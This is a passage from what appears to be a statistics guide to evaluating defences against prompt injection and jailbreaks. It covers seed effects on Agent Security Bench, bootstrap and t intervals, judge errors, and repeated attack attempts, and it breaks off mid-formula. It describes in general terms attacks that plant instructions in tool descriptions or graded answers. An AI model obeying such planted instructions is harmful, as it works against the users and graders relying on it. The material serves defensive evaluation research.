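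### A small effect on an agent benchmark

Bounite and Iklassov used both kinds of relabelling test on defences for AI agents. They worked mainly with Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has 400 cases. Each case offers the agent two ordinary tools and one attacker's tool with a planted instruction in its description. The benchmark program stores the tool names in a Python set, so a number called the hash seed determines where the attacker's tool appears in the list. Python draws a new hash seed each time a program starts unless the user fixes it.

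One study tested seven open-weight agents on servers set up to give repeatable answers. Two runs with the same hash seed gave identical verdicts on all 400 cases. Changing the seed altered an average of 2.3% to 14.2% of verdicts, depending on the agent, and up to 17% for Llama-3.1-8B, the most sensitive. The attack success rate (ASR) moved by at most 5 points because most changes cancelled out. The verdict never differed in the 5,439 comparisons where both seeds put the tools in the same order.

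Sorting the tools by name makes the order stable but creates a bias. The attackers' tools in ASB have names that begin with a capital letter, and capitals sort before lowercase letters, so the attacker's tool always comes first. Llama-3.1-8B had an ASR of 48.2% with the sorted list and 29.5% with the list reversed. Bounite and Iklassov instead shuffled the tools separately for each case, using a recorded random key. Each key gives one reproducible run and serves as a seed in the tests.

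The separate shuffles also make the noise easier to predict. Running an undefended agent under several seeds tests the formula √(D/(2nK)), which assumes that verdicts vary independently between cases. With hash seeds, the variance of the ASR averaged 1.7 times the predicted value over the seven agents. In simulations with independent cases, a ratio that large occurred only 1.6% of the time. One hash seed sets the order of the tools in every case of a run, so it contributes to σ_s². For Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation was 2.09 points against a prediction of 1.33. The excess corresponds to a σ_s of about 1.6 points, although five seeds give only a rough estimate. With a separate shuffle for each case, the average variance ratio was 0.9.

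To measure power, they planted effects of known size. They ran Llama-3.1-8B without a defence under twelve keys, assigned six runs at random to each arm, and changed a random set of cases to failed attacks in every run of one arm. They repeated this 2,000 times for each effect size. The randomisation test detected a three-point effect in 100% of the repetitions and a two-point effect in 74.5%. McNemar's test on a single run per arm detected them in 29.5% and 12.8%, respectively. Much of this gap comes from using twelve runs instead of two, so the comparison is weak evidence about which test is better for the same number of runs.

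The results agree well with the t distribution. The ASRs under the twelve keys had a standard deviation of 1.21 points. With that spread, a t-test with six runs per arm has a power of about 0.97 for a three-point effect and 0.73 for a two-point effect. With four runs per arm, the randomisation test detected the three-point effect in only 65% of repetitions, whereas a t-test would have a power of about 0.83. The randomisation test has less power because its p-values are coarse, and with four runs per arm only a complete separation of the arms is significant. However, all 2,000 repetitions divide up the same twelve runs, and a planted effect is the same in every run, so a detection rate of 100% in this pool does not guarantee the same rate in another. Bounite and Iklassov therefore present the rates as an illustration of power.

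The next test used a real defence with a small effect, the sandwich defence, which repeats the user's task after every tool result. It lowered the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B by 4.5 points with one hash seed and by 1.8 points with another. Two undefended runs of this agent can differ by 5 points, so neither result alone is strong evidence that the defence works.

With six keys for the defended runs and six others for the undefended ones, the estimated reduction in ASR was 3.2 points. The undefended agent happened to have an ASR 1.6 points higher under the defended runs' keys than under the other six, which hid part of the effect. Using the same eight keys in both arms removed this imbalance. The ASR was lower with the defence under every key, by 4.6 points on average.

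By then they had looked at the data several times. They had started with four keys per arm, noticed that no result could remain significant after correcting for six comparisons, and extended the experiment. They therefore specified a final test in advance, with eight new keys in both arms. The defence lowered the ASR under all eight keys, by 3.5 to 6.0 points and 4.8 on average. The p-value was 0.0078, the smallest possible with eight pairs, and 0.016 after correction for the test's two comparisons. In the other comparison, on the agent Qwen3.5-9B, the ASR rose by 0.3 points, which was not significant.

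The eight differences have a standard deviation of 0.83 points. It would be about 1.7 if the defended and undefended runs had the same spread and were unrelated, so matching the keys roughly halved the noise. A paired t-test on the differences gives a 95% interval of 4.1 to 5.5 points for the reduction. This interval accounts for variation in tool order on these 400 cases, but not for the choice of cases, which come from only ten scenarios.

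Bounite and Iklassov also apply a much stricter test, intended for results where someone may have picked a favourable seed. It counts every verdict that changes with the seed as a change in the defence's favour. Between the two hash seeds, 59 verdicts changed without the defence and 44 with it, so the effect would have to exceed 103/400, or 25.8 points, to pass. The sandwich defence fails this test by a wide margin even though its effect is real. In the experiment with planted effects, the strict test did not detect even a ten-point effect on Llama-3.1-8B.

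A reduction of 4.8 points is larger than most of the effects in ASB, which reports 39 effects of three defences on thirteen models, each as a single number without repeated runs. The median effect was 2.75 points, and 32 of the 39 were no larger than 5 points. In the later experiments, changing only the hash seed changed an agent's ASR by up to 5 points, though those experiments used different models, whose sensitivity to the hash seed may have differed.

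The evidence comes mainly from one benchmark with an unusual flaw, and the agents in the defence comparisons had at most 32 billion parameters. The sandwich defence also involves no training. Running eight keys per arm took between 8 and 38 hours on one graphics processor, depending on the agent. For adversarial training, eight seeds per arm would mean training sixteen models.

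## Bootstrap confidence intervals from few seeds

Welch's interval for recipe B's advantage, 1.7 to 18.3 percentage points, assumes that ASRs are normally distributed across seeds, which can't be checked with three checkpoints. The bootstrap resamples the observed values instead of assuming a distribution, but its intervals are usually too narrow with few seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrap intervals as often more robust than normal ones and includes code for them.

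### The percentile bootstrap, worked by hand

For one defence with S runs, the simplest version has four steps.

1. Draw S values at random from the S observed ASRs, with replacement, so that one value can appear several times and another not at all.
2. Calculate the mean of the drawn values.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times, often 10,000.
4. Sort the means. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the limits of the 95% interval.

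To compare two algorithms, Colas and colleagues resample each algorithm's results separately, subtract one mean from the other, and use percentiles of the differences as the confidence interval. They count a difference as significant if the interval excludes zero.

The three checkpoints from recipe A had ASRs of 36%, 40% and 44%. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely ways to draw three values in order with replacement, so the bootstrap can be done by hand.

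| Mean of the resample | 36% | 37.3% | 38.7% | 40% | 41.3% | 42.7% | 44% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of resamples | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The lowest possible resample mean is 36%, which occurs only when 36% is drawn three times. The probability of this is 1/27, or 3.7%, which is more than 2.5%, so the 2.5th percentile is 36%. By the same argument, the 97.5th percentile is 44%, so the nominal 95% interval is the range of the three observations.

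That range misses the true mean only if all three runs fall on the same side of it. If the distribution is symmetric, each run is equally likely to fall above or below the mean, so all three fall above it with probability 1/8 and below it with probability 1/8. The interval so constructed covers the true mean 75% of the time.

Drawing more resamples does not help. With 10,000 draws, about 370 of the means equal 36%, so the 250th smallest is also 36%. A million draws would estimate the probabilities of the same 27 outcomes more precisely and give the same interval.

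The resamples of the two recipes can be paired in 27 × 27 = 729 ways. The bootstrap interval for the difference between the recipes runs from 6 to 14 points, less than half the width of Welch's interval. The randomisation test, which also assumes no particular distribution, gave a p-value of 0.10 for the same six numbers.

### Two missing corrections

Each value in a resample is a random pick from the S observed ASRs. The variance of such a pick is the sum of the squared deviations from the observed mean divided by S, whereas the usual estimate s² divides by S − 1. The resampled means therefore have a standard deviation of

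√((S − 1)/S) × s/√S

which is smaller than the ordinary standard error, s/√S. With three seeds the factor is 0.82.

The bootstrap interval also lacks the correction that Student's t distribution makes. When the resampled means are roughly normal, the interval extends 1.96 of their standard deviations on either side, as if the team knew the spread between seeds exactly. With three seeds, that standard deviation is about 0.82 standard errors, so the half-width is about 1.60 standard errors. A correct interval for normal data needs a half-width of 4.30.

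The coverage is approximately the probability that a t variable with S − 1 degrees of freedom lies within plus or minus the smaller multiple. For a comparison of two recipes with equal seed variances, the same calculation with 2(S − 1) degrees of freedom gives the false alarm rate.

| Seeds per arm | Standard errors on each side, bootstrap | Standard errors needed for one mean | Coverage for one mean | False alarms when comparing two recipes |
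|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.60 | 4.30 | 75% | 18% |
| 5 | 1.75 | 2.78 | 85% | 12% |
| 10 | 1.86 | 2.26 | 90% | 8% |
| 20 | 1.91 | 2.09 | 93% | 6% |

Raising the nominal level, for example to 99%, can widen a percentile interval only as far as the range of the observed values, because no mean of resampled values can lie outside that range. For a symmetric distribution, the range of S values covers the mean with probability 1 − 2/2^S, which is 87.5% for four seeds and 93.75% for five. A single arm therefore needs at least six seeds before any percentile interval can reach 95% coverage. The sign-flip test needs six pairs for the same reason.

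### False alarm rates in real training runs

The false alarm rate of about 12% calculated above for five seeds is close to the rate of about 10% that Colas and colleagues measured in real runs. They say the rate exceeds 5% because small samples cannot represent the distribution they come from. When discussing the experiment, they warn against using the bootstrap with fewer than 10 samples, but in their final recommendations they raise the minimum to 20 and prefer Welch's test. The same calculation gives a rate of about 6% even with 20 samples.

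In their pilot with the simulated running robot, Welch's test found no significant difference, but the bootstrap interval for the difference of 1,382 ran from 795 to 2,692, which excludes zero. (The lower limit looks too high. The standard deviations they report imply a value near 75, which would still exclude zero.) The later experiment with ten seeds found a significant difference, so the bootstrap was right in this case. Their other example compared a program with itself over five seeds, and the bootstrap interval wrongly excluded the true difference of zero, running from 259 to 1,564.

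*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a similar example with one learning algorithm on one simulated task. With 10 runs, four of the intervals it compares missed the mean of 250 runs. About 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals in this case, but a more skewed distribution would need more.

### Resampling cases, seeds or both

Everything so far has resampled seeds, but many papers resample test cases. The choice determines which claim the interval supports.

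In the running example with three checkpoints per recipe and 400 shared cases, the team could draw 400 cases with replacement and keep the six checkpoints fixed. The interval then describes how these six checkpoints would do on new cases. If the team draws checkpoints and keeps the cases fixed, the interval describes the recipes on these 400 cases. To make a claim about the recipes on new cases, the team has to draw both checkpoints and cases in every repetition. The table gives the average standard error from each kind of resampling, using the variances assumed earlier (a seed effect of 3 points, ω² of 0.07 and σ_e² of 0.04).

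| What the team resamples | Claim | Bootstrap standard error | Correct standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | These checkpoints, on new cases | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |
| Seeds | The recipes, on these cases | 2.1 points | 2.6 points |
| Seeds and cases | The recipes, on new cases | 2.7 points | 2.9 points |

The bootstrap works well for cases because there are 400 of them. But if the team used this interval to claim that one recipe is better, it would be wrong about 29% of the time when the recipes were equally good. The last row looks almost right partly by luck. Resampling both seeds and cases counts the leftover noise more than once, which offsets some of the shrinkage from having only three seeds. The interval is still too narrow because it lacks the t correction.

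When both defences face the same cases, each bootstrap repetition has to use the same drawn cases for both, or the interval loses the benefit of pairing. If several prompts come from one template, the team has to draw whole templates rather than individual prompts.

### A worked design with 18 attack searches

Gros and Gleave (2026) resampled both in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*. They studied language models that grade other models' answers, which may contain text written to manipulate the grade. The defence they tested presents the answer to the grading model as if a software tool had returned it. Developers tell models to give tool output less authority than a user's instructions, so this should weaken any instructions in the answer.

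For each combination of grading model, task and prompt layout, they ran 18 automated attack searches, using three attacker models with six seeds each. Each search refined its attack on 20 items over seven turns. They then tested the best attack from each search on 60 other items, which gave 18 attack success rates per layout.

Each of 10,000 bootstrap repetitions sampled with replacement, drawing six searches from each attacker model's six and 60 items from the 60. The two layouts under comparison used the same drawn items. Each repetition recalculated the difference in mean ASR, and the percentiles of the 10,000 differences gave the confidence interval.

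On the task of judging whether an answer to a school mathematics problem is correct, the defence made attacks on GPT-5.4 more successful. The mean attack success rate was 28% with everything in one user message and 60% with the mock tool call, an increase of 31.6 points (confidence interval 13.1 to 49.9).

Gros and Gleave note that their intervals are conditional on the three attacker models, because each repetition keeps all three. This makes the intervals narrower. The 18 ASRs had standard deviations of 36 and 39 points, so if all 18 searches were a random sample from one population, the standard error of the difference would be √((36² + 39²)/18), or 12.5 points, and the interval would extend about 24 points on either side. The published interval extends about 18. A small part of the gap comes from the shrinkage factor for six seeds, √(5/6) or 0.91, and most of the rest comes from differences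 between attacker models, which the bootstrap holds fixed. A claim about attacker models in general would have to treat these three as a sample, which raises the same problems as having only three seeds.

Six seeds per attacker model are less of a problem for the narrower claim than six seeds alone would be, because the two arms together contain six groups of six searches. These give 30 degrees of freedom, so the t correction is small, and coverage would be about 92% if all the variation came from the searches. Of the study's 60 comparisons, 29 had intervals entirely above zero, meaning that the mock tool call raised the ASR, and one had an interval entirely below. If the layouts had made no difference, 92% coverage would produce about five intervals that exclude zero, split between the two directions. The overall finding therefore does not depend on the exact coverage, although individual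 results close to zero might.

### Whether 200 cases suffice

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedBench*, use the bootstrap to justify the size of their 200-question test set. They compare ten jailbreaking methods, which try to get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. They drew 1,000 samples of each size, from 10 to 200 questions, and recorded the width of the 95% interval for each method's ASR. At 200 questions the average width was 6.21 points. Since the gaps between methods typically exceed 10 points, they conclude that 200 questions give a power above 90% when comparing two methods.

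The arithmetic is correct for the variation they resampled. An interval 6.21 points wide implies a standard error of 1.6 points for one method and 2.2 for the difference between two separately tested methods. The power to detect a true gap would then be about 99% for a gap of 10 points and about 61% for a gap of 5 points.

The interval's width is proportional to 1/√n at every sample size. Going from 100 to 200 questions reduces it by 29%, and so would going from 200 to 400. This contradicts Huang and colleagues' further claim that the width converges at 200 questions, which they describe as the point of diminishing returns.

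The figures do not apply directly to binary verdicts. GuidedBench scores each response by the share of checklist items it fulfils, with an average of 4.3 items per question, and such scores can vary less than verdicts of 0 or 1. With binary verdicts and ASRs of 40% and 30%, testing each arm on its own 200 cases gives a power of 56%. If both arms use the same 200 cases and their verdicts differ on 16% of them, the power is about 95%.

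The more serious limit is that the analysis resamples only questions. Suppose each method runs once, with a seed that shifts all its scores together by an amount with a standard deviation of 3 points, as in the running example. The standard error of a difference between methods is then √(2.2² + 2 × 3²), or 4.8 points. Because the interval from resampled questions leaves out the seed effect, two equally effective methods would appear significantly different about 36% of the time. A correct test would have 55% power to detect a gap of 10 points, and only 65% even with unlimited questions.

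This applies to attacks that run one search to find a prompt for the whole set of questions. When an attack searches separately for each question, resampling the questions already captures most of the variation between runs.

ASR also varies with the target model. Huang and colleagues report the standard deviation of each method's ASR across target models, divided by its mean. This ratio ranged from 0.10 to 0.95 among the six methods that can run against all five models because they need no access to a model's internals. A method with a mean ASR of 20% and a ratio of 0.95 would have a standard deviation of 19 points across models, so its mean over five models would have a standard error of 8.5 points as an estimate for other models. Two hundred questions are probably enough to compare fixed attacks on these five models, but the bootstrap analysis gives little information about new runs or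 new models.

### When every verdict agrees

If no attack succeeds, every resample consists of zeros and the interval has zero width. Gros and Gleave report such a case in a rerun of one task with GPT-5.4-mini. Both layouts had an ASR of zero in all 18 searches, so the difference between them is given as 0.0 points with an interval from 0.0 to 0.0. Yet if a new search found a working attack 10% of the time, there would still be a 15% chance (0.9^18) that 18 searches all failed.

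A bootstrap interval can have zero width even when the verdicts are not all identical. When Gros and Gleave compare the 75th percentile of the 18 ASRs instead of the mean, one difference for Sonnet 4.6 has an interval from 0.0 to 0.0, although the corresponding interval for the mean runs from 0.0 to 0.4 points. A few attacks succeeded, but so few that the 75th percentile stayed the same in nearly every resample.

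*Injection-Execution Dissociation* uses a bootstrap interval when the verdicts in a condition vary and a Wilson interval when they do not. If either arm of a comparison has no variation, the lower limit for the difference is the first arm's lower Wilson limit minus the second arm's upper limit, and the upper limit is the first arm's upper limit minus the second arm's lower limit. With 40 successes out of 40 in the first arm and 0 out of 40 in the second, the first arm's lower limit is 91.2% and the second arm's upper limit is 8.8%, so the interval for the difference runs from 82.5 to 100 points. This interval is wider than necessary because the method treats both rates as being at their least favourable limits at once. Newcombe's method, which also combines Wilson limits, gives a lower limit of 87.6 points.

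Neither interval can reflect variation that is absent from the data. In the study's tests of Qwen-3.5-122B, the attack succeeded in 60 of 60 runs after one start of the server software and in 0 of 5 after another, with identical weights, prompts and software version. The Wilson interval is 94% to 100% for the first result and 0% to 43% for the second. The server start would be the unit to sample here, but each interval uses data from only one start.

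### Corrected intervals and their limits

The **t interval** makes both corrections that the bootstrap lacks. For recipe A it runs from 30.1% to 49.9%, compared with 36% to 44% for the bootstrap. It is exact for normal data with any number of seeds, but it is unreliable when ASRs are skewed, and its lower limit can be negative when they are near zero. It also has zero width if all the checkpoints have the same ASR.

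**Bootstrap-t.** In this version the team calculates a t value for each resample by subtracting the observed mean from the resample's mean and dividing by the resample's standard error. The percentiles of these t values replace the ones from the t table, so the method can adapt to skewed data. With three seeds the interval is infinitely wide, because 3.7% of resamples contain only the lowest value, which gives a standard error of zero and an infinite t value. With five seeds the limits are finite, but they depend heavily on a few resamples in which the values are almost identical.

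The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap adjusts the percentiles to correct for bias and skewness. Its limits still come from the same resampled means, so they cannot lie outside the observed range. For three evenly spaced values, such as those of recipe A, it makes no correction. BCa suits samples with many independent cases, but it is undefined when all the verdicts agree.

The wild cluster bootstrap keeps all the verdicts from one checkpoint together and randomly reverses the sign of the checkpoint's deviation from the overall mean. In the running example, the six deviations from the overall mean of 35% are 1, 5, 9, −7, −5 and −3 points. Of the 2^6 = 64 patterns of signs, only the original and its mirror image give a t value as large in magnitude as the observed 3.87, so the p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. That is close to the result of Welch's test and well below the randomisation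 test's 0.10, because the method assumes that deviations are symmetric around zero. The method is also approximate, since the team calculates the deviations from an estimated mean, and it becomes unreliable if one arm has only one or two checkpoints.

None of these methods makes three seeds as informative as ten. With three to ten seeds, the t interval is usually the best choice for a claim about recipes. The bootstrap is still useful for the variation between cases.

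### Few runs pooled over many tasks

The best-known argument for the bootstrap with few runs comes from Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They recommend it for experiments with 3 to 10 runs per task, which seems to contradict the advice to use at least 20. However, they apply it to an average over many tasks and consider it less useful for a single task with few runs.

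In their main example, a researcher trains an algorithm separately on each of 26 Atari video games, several times per game, and reports one overall score. Each repetition of a stratified bootstrap draws runs with replacement within every game, then recalculates the overall score. Every repetition includes all 26 games, so the interval describes how the score might vary across new training runs on these games, not how the algorithm would perform on other games.

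Agarwal and colleagues checked the coverage of bootstrap intervals using 200 runs of one algorithm. They drew 10,000 sets of a given size from these runs, built an interval from each set, and counted how often the interval contained the score from all 200. Of the bootstrap methods they compared, the percentile version had the best coverage while keeping the intervals narrow. With three runs, the intervals were still too narrow.

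Pooling runs across games makes the t correction almost unnecessary, because three runs on each of 26 games give 26 × 2 = 52 degrees of freedom instead of 2. The average of so many independent scores is also close to normal. The factor √((S − 1)/S), where S is the number of runs per game, does not change, because each game still has only three runs. For a mean over 26 equally noisy games, the approximate coverage is 88% with three runs per game, 92% with five and 94% with ten.

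Agarwal and colleagues suggest using a higher nominal level for three runs. This works here because the resampled averages are no longer confined to the range of three numbers. By the same approximation, a nominal 98.6% interval would cover the true mean 95% of the time. Drawing two runs per game instead of three in each resample would also remove most of the error, because it restores the correct standard error.

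The width of the interval also depends on how scores are combined across tasks. On these games, the median over tasks varied so much that Agarwal and colleagues estimated it needs 50 to 100 runs. They prefer the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of all the scores and averages the rest. It gave much narrower intervals with the same runs. Its drawback for comparing defences is that discarding the highest quarter of ASRs removes the most successful attacks.

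A comparison of defences can use this method if its parts have independent seeds. For example, a team might train 26 different base models three times with each of two recipes and report the average reduction in ASR. The errors from the 156 separate training runs would then largely cancel, as they do across games.

Dividing one set of test cases into ten families of attacks does not have the same effect, because the same three checkpoints are tested on all ten families. A weak checkpoint tends to have a higher ASR in every family. If the team resampled checkpoints separately within each family, it would treat one seed effect as ten independent ones. In the running example, the part of the standard error due to seeds would appear to be about 0.6 points instead of 2.4. The team has to resample whole checkpoints, each with its results on all ten families, which leaves only three values per arm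 to resample.

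## Judge errors and repeated attack attempts

The sample sizes so far were calculated as if every verdict were correct and every test case were attempted only once. In practice, judges make mistakes and attackers can try again, which adds noise to a comparison and also changes what an ASR measures.

### When the judge errs equally in both arms

Two probabilities describe a judge's errors. Its sensitivity, Se, is the probability that it records a 1 when the attack really succeeded. Its specificity, Sp, is the probability that it records a 0 when the attack really failed. If the true ASR is p, the judge reports on average

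reported ASR = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p) = (Se + Sp − 1) × p + (1 − Sp)

If Se and Sp are the same in both arms, the last term cancels when the team subtracts one ASR from the other. The reported difference is therefore the true difference times (Se + Sp − 1). Statisticians call this factor Youden's J, and it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random.

If the true ASRs are 40% and 30%, and the judge's Se and Sp are both 0.9, the measured ASRs are 42% and 34%, a difference of 8 points instead of 10. Putting these measured rates into the formula for separate cases gives 574 cases per arm, compared with 354 for a perfect judge. The table gives results for other judges and for rare successes.

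| Se and Sp | Reported ASRs for 40% and 30% | Cases per arm | Cases per arm for 1% and 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% and 30% | 354 | 4,670 |
| 0.95 | 41% and 32% | 446 | about 41,500 |
| 0.9 | 42% and 34% | 574 | about 93,000 |
| 0.8 | 44% and 38% | 1,051 | about 284,000 |

Rare successes require such large samples because false positives outnumber them. When sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 and the true ASR is 1%, the measured ASR is 10.8%, of which 9.9 points are failed attacks counted as successes. Specificity therefore matters far more than sensitivity here. If the judge never counted a failed attack as a success but still missed a tenth of the real successes, the experiment would need only about 5,200 cases per arm.

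Pairing loses much of its advantage when the judge makes errors. In the running example with shared cases, 16% of cases were discordant and the team needed 124 cases in total. If the judge's errors on the two responses to a case are independent, they create new disagreements. The discordant share rises to 28%, the measured difference between the defences shrinks to 8 points, and the team needs 344 cases.

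### When the errors differ between arms

Judge errors that are equally common for both defences reduce power but do not cause extra false alarms, because two equally good defences still get the same reported ASR on average. Unequal error rates can create a false difference. Suppose both defences have a true ASR of 40%, but defence B trains the model to surround its answers with warnings, and the judge's sensitivity on those answers falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The reported ASR is then 42% for A and 34% for B, the same as if B had lowered the true ASR to 30%. Adding cases does not remove this false difference and makes it more likely to be statistically significant.

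Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each have a true ASR of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the reported ASRs are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of real successes on the first system and 90% on the second, and wrongly flags 16% and 30% of failures. With 100 separate cases per system, a test would find a significant difference about 52% of the time, and with 400 cases about 98% of the time. Reporting one accuracy figure per system would not reveal the problem, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack method.

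There is good reason to expect such differences. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe answers for harmful ones, but rarely made this mistake with other models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) found that judges validated on one model's outputs become less reliable on other models and defences, because the wording of the responses changes. A defence that changes how a model writes can therefore change the measured ASR without stopping any attacks.

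### Asking the judge several times

A model judge that samples its verdict at random can also disagree with itself. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, measured how much this matters for four attacks on five open-weight models, with two versions of the classifier Llama Guard as judges. They counted an attack as successful only if the judge returned a harmful verdict every time it was asked. Requiring ten harmful verdicts out of ten, instead of one out of one, lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points. With the judge's temperature at zero, the two rules gave the same ASR. Raising the temperature to 1 reduced one attack's ASR under the ten-verdict rule from 86% to 32%. (Their introduction describes this 54-point change as an inflation of the single-verdict ASR, but the detailed results show a fall under the stricter rule.)

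Requiring ten positive verdicts in a row discards real successes as well as false positives, so a lower attack success rate (ASR) under this rule does not show that a single verdict overstates the ASR. If each verdict independently has a sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) of 0.9, all ten are positive for only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of real successes. False positives almost disappear, but J (Se + Sp − 1) falls from 0.8 to 0.35, and comparing ASRs of 40% and 30% takes about 1,380 cases per arm instead of 574. A majority vote over three such verdicts would raise Se and Sp to 0.972 and lower the requirement to 402 cases per arm. In practice the gain would be smaller, since a judge that misreads a response will often misread it again. Setting the judge's temperature to zero makes its verdicts repeatable but does not correct these misreadings.

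The targets in the study had between 1 and 70 billion parameters and relatively weak safety training, so the effect size may differ for commercial systems. Monteuuis and colleagues also report ASR differences of up to 50 points between attack seeds. Each of those runs used only ten prompts, so one changed verdict moved the ASR by 10 points.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

If people label some of the responses, the team can estimate Se and Sp and correct the reported ASR. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. It solves the earlier equation for the true rate:

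corrected ASR = (reported ASR + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

A reported ASR of 42% becomes (0.42 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8, or 40%. The correction has a price, because Se and Sp are themselves estimates. With n judged cases and a separate labelled sample containing m₁ real successes and m₀ real failures, the variance of the corrected ASR is approximately

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

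where r is the reported ASR and θ the corrected one. In simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7, 1,000 judged cases and 200 labels, Lee and colleagues found that intervals from this variance, with a small-sample adjustment, had close to 95% coverage. Intervals around the uncorrected ASR almost never contained the true value, except at a few rates where the two kinds of error happened to cancel.

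Suppose the team uses the judge to score 574 cases per arm and has people label another 200 responses per arm, chosen at random. If the team knew the judge's Se and Sp exactly, the corrected difference would have a standard error of 3.6 points and the power would be 0.8. Estimating Se and Sp from the labels raises the standard error to 5.2 points and lowers the power to 0.49. Ignoring the judge and comparing only the 200 human labels in each arm would give a higher power, 0.56.

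Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which the corrected judge beats human labels alone. For a judge with equal Se and Sp and an unlimited supply of judged cases, the true ASR must be within √(1/2 − 1/(4J²)) of one half. If Se and Sp are both 0.9, the ASR must be between 17% and 83%. A judge with both below about 0.85 never meets the condition. None of the seven model judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, met it. Good defences often have ASRs below 17%, so this correction is least useful in the range where many defences are compared.

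A method called PPI++ uses the labels more efficiently. It starts from the ASR in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by how far the judge's ASR on the other cases differs from the judge's ASR on the labelled ones:

estimate = human ASR + λ × (judge's ASR on the other cases − judge's ASR on the labelled cases)

The weight λ is the one that minimises the variance, so a poor judge gets a weight near zero and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. With this λ, m labels and n other cases, the variance is θ(1 − θ)/m × [1 − ρ² × n/(n + m)], where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In the example, ρ is about 0.79 for defence A and 0.77 for B. The same 574 judged cases and 200 labels per arm then give a standard error of 3.5 points and a power of 0.82.

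PPI++ assumes that the labelled responses are a fair sample of the arm. Lee and colleagues show that the original version of the method is biased if the share of real successes differs between the labelled set and the test set. The Rogan–Gladen formula remains valid in that case, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. A team can avoid the bias by labelling a random sample of responses from the experiment itself.

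Labelling responses from only one arm and using the same Se and Sp for both would save money, but it would bias the comparison when the judge's error rates differ between arms. In the example where B's warnings lowered the judge's sensitivity, correcting B's reported 34% with A's error rates gives 30%, which increases the false difference from 8 points to 10. Labels from B's own responses would show that the judge's sensitivity there is 0.7, and the corrected rate would be (0.34 − 0.1)/0.6, or 40%.

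Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a shared correction can increase the error in a comparison. He compared the accuracy of two models on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3 points. The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and the formula divides by J, which magnifies any mismatch. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 14.9 points.

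Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference in J between them, with confidence intervals. Checking that this difference is small is necessary, but a small difference does not prove that the systems can safely share a correction. In mathematics, the two models' accuracies differed by only 0.3 points and the intervals for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction produced significant gaps of 5.7 and 8.9 points with the two judges.

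### Success within k attempts

An attacker who fails once can often try again, so many studies count a case as a success if any of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success against defence A and a 0.5% chance against defence B, and these rates are the same for every case. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then 63% against A and 39% against B. Detecting this difference takes about 65 cases per arm, compared with 4,670 when each case gets a single attempt. However, 65 cases with 100 attempts each require 6,500 attempts per arm, so the repeated-attempt design needs fewer cases but more attempts. If the team stops each case at its first success, it makes an average of 63 attempts per case against A and 79 against B, and the total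 across both arms is about the same as in the single-attempt design.

Running all 100 attempts lets the team estimate the success rate for every smaller k from the same data. For a case with s successes in M attempts, the probability that a random choice of k attempts contains at least one success is 1 − C(M − s, k)/C(M, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 3 successes in 100 attempts, the estimate for k = 10 is 27%. The team averages these values over the cases and, as with repeated answers, calculates the standard error from the case averages.

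Judge errors accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, independently each time, a defence that no attack beats will show a 63% attack success rate within 100 attempts. A specificity of 0.999 lowers that rate to 9.5%. For the two defences above, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99 would report 85% and 77% instead of 63% and 39%, and the team would need about 330 cases per arm instead of 65.

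The attempts also have to differ from one another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Depth, Not Breadth* that, in part of their experiment, the hundred supposed attempts per case were copies of a single attempt. They recommend counting the distinct responses for each case.

### Why unequal cases break the extrapolation

The rise from 1% to 63% assumes that every case has the same 1% chance. If one case in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do, the single-attempt ASR is also 1%, but it stays at 1% after 100 attempts. With a single-attempt ASR of 1%, the ASR after 100 attempts can therefore be anywhere from 1% to 63%.

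The ranking of two defences can also change with the number of attempts. If defence A has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the case, and defence B always fails on 2% of cases and never on the rest, B looks worse after one attempt and far better after 100.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a method called SABER to predict success over many attempts from a smaller number. They assume that the success probabilities of the cases follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The mean is α/(α + β), and a small α puts many cases close to zero. Given its probability, each case's attempts are independent. Averaging over the cases then gives, for a large number of attempts N,

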